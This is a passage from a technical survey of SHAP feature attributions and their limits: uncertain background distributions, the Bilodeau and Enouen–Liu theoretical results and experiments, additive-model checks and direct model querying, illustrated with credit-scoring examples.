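| 3/4 | 0.250 | 0.188 each |

If the bank knows only that $p_3$ lies between these values, feature 3's score may range from 0.083 to 0.250, and the feature may rank first or last. The bank can still conclude that all three features count in the applicant's favour, because all their possible scores are positive.

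The order of two features can be certain even when their score intervals overlap. For example, if $p_2 = 0.5$, $p_3 = 0.6$ and nothing is known about $p_1$, feature 3 scores between 0.15 and 0.25 and feature 2 between 0.15 and 0.20. But both scores rise with $p_1$, and feature 3's score is never below feature 2's. To establish a ranking, the analyst has to compare the features under each distribution. Cifuentes and colleagues call a feature dominant over another if its score is at least as high under every distribution in the range.

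The formula is linear in each probability separately, so the extreme scores occur at the corners of the range, where every probability is at its lowest or highest value. Two corners were enough in the table because only $p_3$ varied. With 20 uncertain probabilities there are more than a million corners. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees, although a single SHAP score for a tree can be computed in polynomial time under these assumptions. Their analysis covers only independent features with two values.

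On a real data set, most rankings depended on which distribution in the range was used, even among the top three features. The rankings became less sensitive to this choice as the estimate of the distribution became more precise. The bank can therefore use the intervals to judge whether more data about the population would be worth collecting, but not whether future customers are the right comparison.

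### Reporting the choice

Stiller and colleagues advise researchers always to report the baseline along with the scores, since scores from different baselines may be unrelated. Sarpong and Commey extend this advice to the other assumptions behind an attribution in a ten-item checklist for published studies. They argue that no method is free of assumptions, and the checklist asks authors to state the choices that define their scores. These fall into five groups:

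- the value function;
- the reference, which is their term for the baseline;
- the path from baseline to input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients;
- the perturbation distribution, for methods that study altered copies of the input;
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass the output back through a network's layers.

For SHAP, the value function and the reference matter most. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population mean and samples of the training data as common references. They also list references designed for one kind of input, such as a blurred image or a paraphrase of a sentence.

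Given the measurements above, a reader told that a study "used SHAP with 100 background rows" would also need to know which population the rows came from, the model's average output on them, and how much the scores changed with a new sample. The rule for selecting the rows matters too, because whoever selects them can hide a feature's influence. If every background row matches the applicant on a feature, that feature's interventional score is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. An auditor has some protection against this if the bank fixes its selection rule before calculating any scores.

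## Whether models trained on real data escape the worst case

A bank that must select background rows by a fixed rule can't choose rows to hide a feature, but the main impossibility theorem still applies to the scores it calculates. The theorem doesn't show how often these scores are misleading when the model is trained on real data.

### Models with a random coefficient

Bilodeau and colleagues move away from the worst case by drawing the model at random. Their models have one feature and the form

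$$f(x) = a x^n - x ,$$

where the coefficient $a$ is random. They prove in Proposition 3.10 that the sign of the score is wrong about the local direction between 25% and 50% of the time. The lower bound in their proof is slightly higher, at 0.2858. The proof also needs the baseline to have a mean of zero, a condition that the proposition does not state.

A simplified version shows where the errors come from. Let the input be 1 and the single baseline 0, and let $a$ be spread evenly between 0 and 2. The slope at the input is $na - 1$ and the score is $a - 1$. The output therefore rises with the feature whenever $a$ is above $1/n$, but the score is positive only when $a$ is above 1. For any $a$ in between, the sign is wrong, which happens with probability

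$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) .$$

That is 25% for $n = 2$ and 45% for $n = 10$, and it approaches 50% as $n$ grows.

The condition on the baseline matters a lot. With $n = 2$ and a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the sign is wrong only 8% of the time. With a baseline of −0.5, the score is never positive and the sign is wrong 75% of the time.

In the simplified version, someone who ignored the score and always answered "rising" would be wrong with probability $1/(2n)$. This equals the sign's error rate for $n = 2$, but for $n = 10$ it is 5%, compared with 45% for the sign. An analyst who knows the form of the model can still work out the slope exactly from the score, by adding 1 to get $a$. The mistake is to put the dividing line at zero instead of at $1/n - 1$.

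The average-case result is narrower than the worst-case theorem because it covers only one rule for interpreting a score, not every possible rule. It also relies on a family of polynomials that nobody would choose for credit scoring. Still, it shows that errors can be common even when the model has no sharp bends.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks and tested the attributions at 20 inputs. They considered changes of at most 10% of a feature's range. They tested the two tasks for which they had derived theoretical consequences: choosing the direction of a change for recourse, and detecting whether a feature affects the output near the input.

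SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data. (LIME fits a linear model to the model's outputs, with more weight on inputs near the one it explains.) On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

These results are more relevant to practice than the theorem, because nobody designed the networks to make the scores fail. They also fit Han and colleagues' finding that the gradient and SmoothGrad did better than SHAP under random noise. But the networks were small, and larger ones might be more or less nonlinear between the input and the baseline.

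The image results are weak evidence against SHAP in particular, since the gradient did no better. The sign of a nonzero slope gives the direction of the effect of a small enough step, so the gradient may have failed at recourse because a tenth of a pixel's range was too large a step for those networks.

On tabular data, the rule for reading the scores needs as much attention as the scores themselves. In a linear model, a feature's score has the same sign as its slope only if the feature is above its background mean. If half of all applicants are below the mean, a rule that infers the slope's sign from the score's sign is wrong about that half. Because this happens even in a linear model, poor results from the sign alone are not evidence that a network bends sharply. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to divide each score by the feature's difference from its mean, which removes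 these errors in the linear case, and see how many errors remain.

The experiments also leave out boosted decision trees, which generally outperform deep networks on tabular data according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). The gradient's advantage would not carry over to them, because the gradient of a tree's output is zero at almost every input.

People use SHAP scores for recourse and for finding features that a model should ignore. The experiments test those uses, which supports the choice of tasks, even though a defender of SHAP can also object that both tasks concern small changes to one feature.

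### Later evidence on removal and on advice

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these experiments directly. The nearest contrary result comes from *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which tested six models that predict how a shipment will travel. Deleting the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average and flipped 22.5% of the predictions. Deleting five random features changed the probabilities by 4.7 points and flipped 5.2%. Keeping every yes-or-no feature at 0 or 1 gave similar results, with changes of 19.3 points for SHAP's top five and 5.9 for random ones.

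This is good evidence that SHAP finds features that trained models use. It does not contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which covers a different kind of change from deletion. The rising and falling models in its proof would both pass a deletion test, because moving the feature to its baseline value lowers both outputs by the same amount.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a more mixed result for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. It scored patterns in the model's internal activity, which a second network had extracted, and compared the scores with the effects of switching those patterns off. Over 100 sentences, SHAP scores for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effects better than scores averaged over many sentences. The individual scores also seemed better at identifying which patterns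 mattered most, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only patterns active in the sentence. This test also relied on switching patterns off, so it does not show that slightly increasing a pattern's activity would have the effect its score suggests.

An insurance example comes closer to recourse. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the results of a search for changes that would lower one policyholder's predicted loss ratio, a measure of expected claims. The model predicted 0.40 for this building, against an average of 0.32. Basement type had the largest score in absolute terms, and three of the four changes the search recommended involved it, so to that extent the scores were a useful guide to what to change.

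The SHAP scores were much less useful as advice. A reader could easily take the score of −0.041 for basement type to mean that the basement was already an advantage and best left alone. Six of the ten features in the SHAP list were either impossible for the policyholder to change or unknowable before a loss. The scores of the other four added up to about −0.002, while the recommended changes would lower the predicted loss ratio to between 0.17 and 0.34. The paper acknowledges that one policyholder cannot establish how common this is, but the case involves a trained model and a question that its user would really ask.

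### Scores along a feature's whole range

In a reply published at ICLR 2025, Enouen and Liu argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' tests are unfair in a more basic way, because they require the analyst to infer how the model behaves over an interval from the scores at a single point. Enouen and Liu restate the tests for an analyst who has SHAP scores along each feature's whole range.

The SHAP trace is the set of all features' scores recorded as each feature in turn varies over all its possible values, while the others stay fixed at their values in an input $x^*$. The trace makes the rising and falling models from the proof of the main theorem easy to tell apart, because their scores match at $x^*$ but differ as soon as the feature's value changes.

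Enouen and Liu prove that the trace is enough to pass every possible test, not just tests of local behaviour, exactly when the models under consideration have no interactions. One half of the proof is constructive. Without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature, so the analyst can add up the separate curves,

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{j} \phi_j(x_1^*, \dots, x_j, \dots, x_d^*) ,$$

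and recover the whole model up to a constant. Any question about changes in the output then has an answer.

When features interact, the sum of the attribution curves can differ from the model's output. For the loan model $x_1 + x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, a trace starting at $(1,1)$ gives an arrears curve of $1.5x_1$ and a debt curve of $0.5x_2$. The model rebuilt from these curves outputs 4 for an applicant at $(2,2)$, while the real model outputs 6.

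The theorem also shows that no method of using the trace can always repair this. The earlier pair of models that agree on a narrow cross through $(0.5, 0.5)$ is an example. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 or −1 away from the cross. Starting from $(0.5, 0.5)$, every score in the trace is zero for both models, because the values of 1 and −1 cancel in every average. But moving both features to 0.6 changes the second model's output from 0 to 1 and leaves the first model's at 0.

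This half requires a rich class of candidate models, so the proof assumes that the class includes at least all models without interactions. If the only candidates were 0 and $x_1x_2$, for example, the scores could be enough to tell them apart despite the interaction.

Even when features interact, the trace is enough to answer the questions that Bilodeau and colleagues asked, because their tests change one feature at a time and the changes in all the scores still add up to the change in the output. Enouen and Liu conclude that such tests cannot reveal what they regard as SHAP's true limitation, its handling of interactions.

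### How much of the original result survives

Enouen and Liu say that their theorem does not conflict with the earlier impossibility result, which concerns the scores at a single input. A rejected applicant or a doctor with one patient usually has only those scores, so the new theorem does not help them. The models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are additive, so even a guarantee that a model has no interactions would not make a single list of scores sufficient.

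The reply matters more to an analyst who studies a model through many explanations. It shows that the failure comes from seeing too few scores, and that the missing information is available in an additive model. But each point in the usual plot of SHAP scores represents a different person, as in Günther and colleagues' plots of age scores. The other features also differ between points, so the plot is not a trace of how the score changes with one feature alone.

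A proper trace also takes far more computation than local questions require. For ten features, with ten points along each and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP needs more than 10 million model runs to evaluate every coalition, while measuring how the output changes directly takes 100 runs.

### The additive-model check

Because their theorem depends on the absence of interactions, Enouen and Liu propose checking for them by training an additive model on the same data and comparing its accuracy with that of the black box. If the additive model is as accurate, they say SHAP explanations "can generally be trusted" for that data set. If it is less accurate, the black box is probably using interactions that the scores obscure.

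The table shows their results on three data sets. The last column is for models that are additive except for a limited set of interactions. For the bird photographs, the additive model scores each patch of the image separately and adds up the scores.

| Task and measure | Black box | Additive model | With some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (normalised error, lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
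| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family in photographs (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

The purely additive model falls short every time. For bike rentals, this is largely because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, and adding 20 small groups of interacting features closed the gap. On the bird photographs, even interactions within blocks of three by three patches left a large gap, although Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive design might reduce it.

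Other evidence suggests that many tabular data sets would come closer to passing. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small data sets, but weaker where complicated interactions dominate. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the interactions in several standard classifiers and found that competitive accuracy seemed to require some interaction, though some classifiers contained more than their accuracy seemed to require.

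That last finding shows that the check, which compares accuracy, can miss interactions in a black box, because equally accurate models can work differently. For instance, if two features are always equal in the data, the product $x_1x_2$ and the additive model $x_1^2$ make identical predictions. But at $(2,2)$, a small increase in $x_1$ alone has twice the effect in the second model. Enouen and Liu also suggest training the additive model to reproduce the black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. This test is stricter, but in this example it would still find no difference unless it included inputs where the features differ.

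Correlation causes a further problem, because Enouen and Liu use the conditional value function. They prove that when features are correlated, an additive model can still have interactions in the sense their theorem requires. For example, the model $f = x_1$ is additive. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the conditional score for $x_2$ is $0.4x_2$. A reader of that curve would expect an increase in $x_2$ to raise the output, even though the model ignores $x_2$. Interventional scores avoid this error, since Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery result for them does not need independent features.

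A large gap in accuracy on this check is a good reason not to treat SHAP curves as a full description of the model. A small gap supports reading the curves as a whole if the features are not strongly correlated, but it does not support reading a single score as a slope.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. Their Theorem 5.1 bounds the number of runs this test needs, and in their example with ten features the number is about 20,000. That is about a fifth of the 102,400 runs KernelSHAP would need for one explanation with 100 background rows.

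For one feature, far fewer evaluations can be enough if the model's slope has a known limit. Suppose the output never changes by more than 5 per unit, and the analyst wants to know about changes between −1 and 1. If the analyst tests 21 values at intervals of 0.1, every value in the range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its output is within 0.25 of a known output. Without a limit on the slope, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a spike between two tested values. Direct querying therefore also needs an assumption about the model, but one the analyst can state and sometimes check.

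The number of evaluations rises steeply when several features change together. With the same 21 values per feature, changing ten features one at a time takes 210 evaluations, but testing every combination takes almost 17 trillion. Random sampling takes fewer, though the number needed can still grow exponentially with the number of features. If an important change in the output occurs only when each of $d$ features falls in a particular half of its range, a random draw finds it with probability $1/2^d$. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,100 draws with ten features and 3.1 million with twenty.

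Bilodeau and colleagues discuss this exponential growth in an appendix, where their count assumes that the model's peak is not at the edge of the region being searched. Many ordinary models break that assumption. For example, a linear model that uses every feature has its peak at a corner. A box centred on a corner has half its width outside the region along each feature, so with ten features, a random draw is 1,024 times less likely to land in it than in a box of the same size entirely inside the region.

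In many applications, only a few combinations of feature changes are of interest, because an applicant can change only some features and only by a limited amount. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) similarly uses sampling to look for combinations of changes that would alter an item's position in a ranking. The method needs no information about how the ranking model works inside.

It requires permission to run the model, which a bank or its auditor has but a rejected applicant usually doesn't. The bank would have to run the queries for the applicant and pass on the answers.
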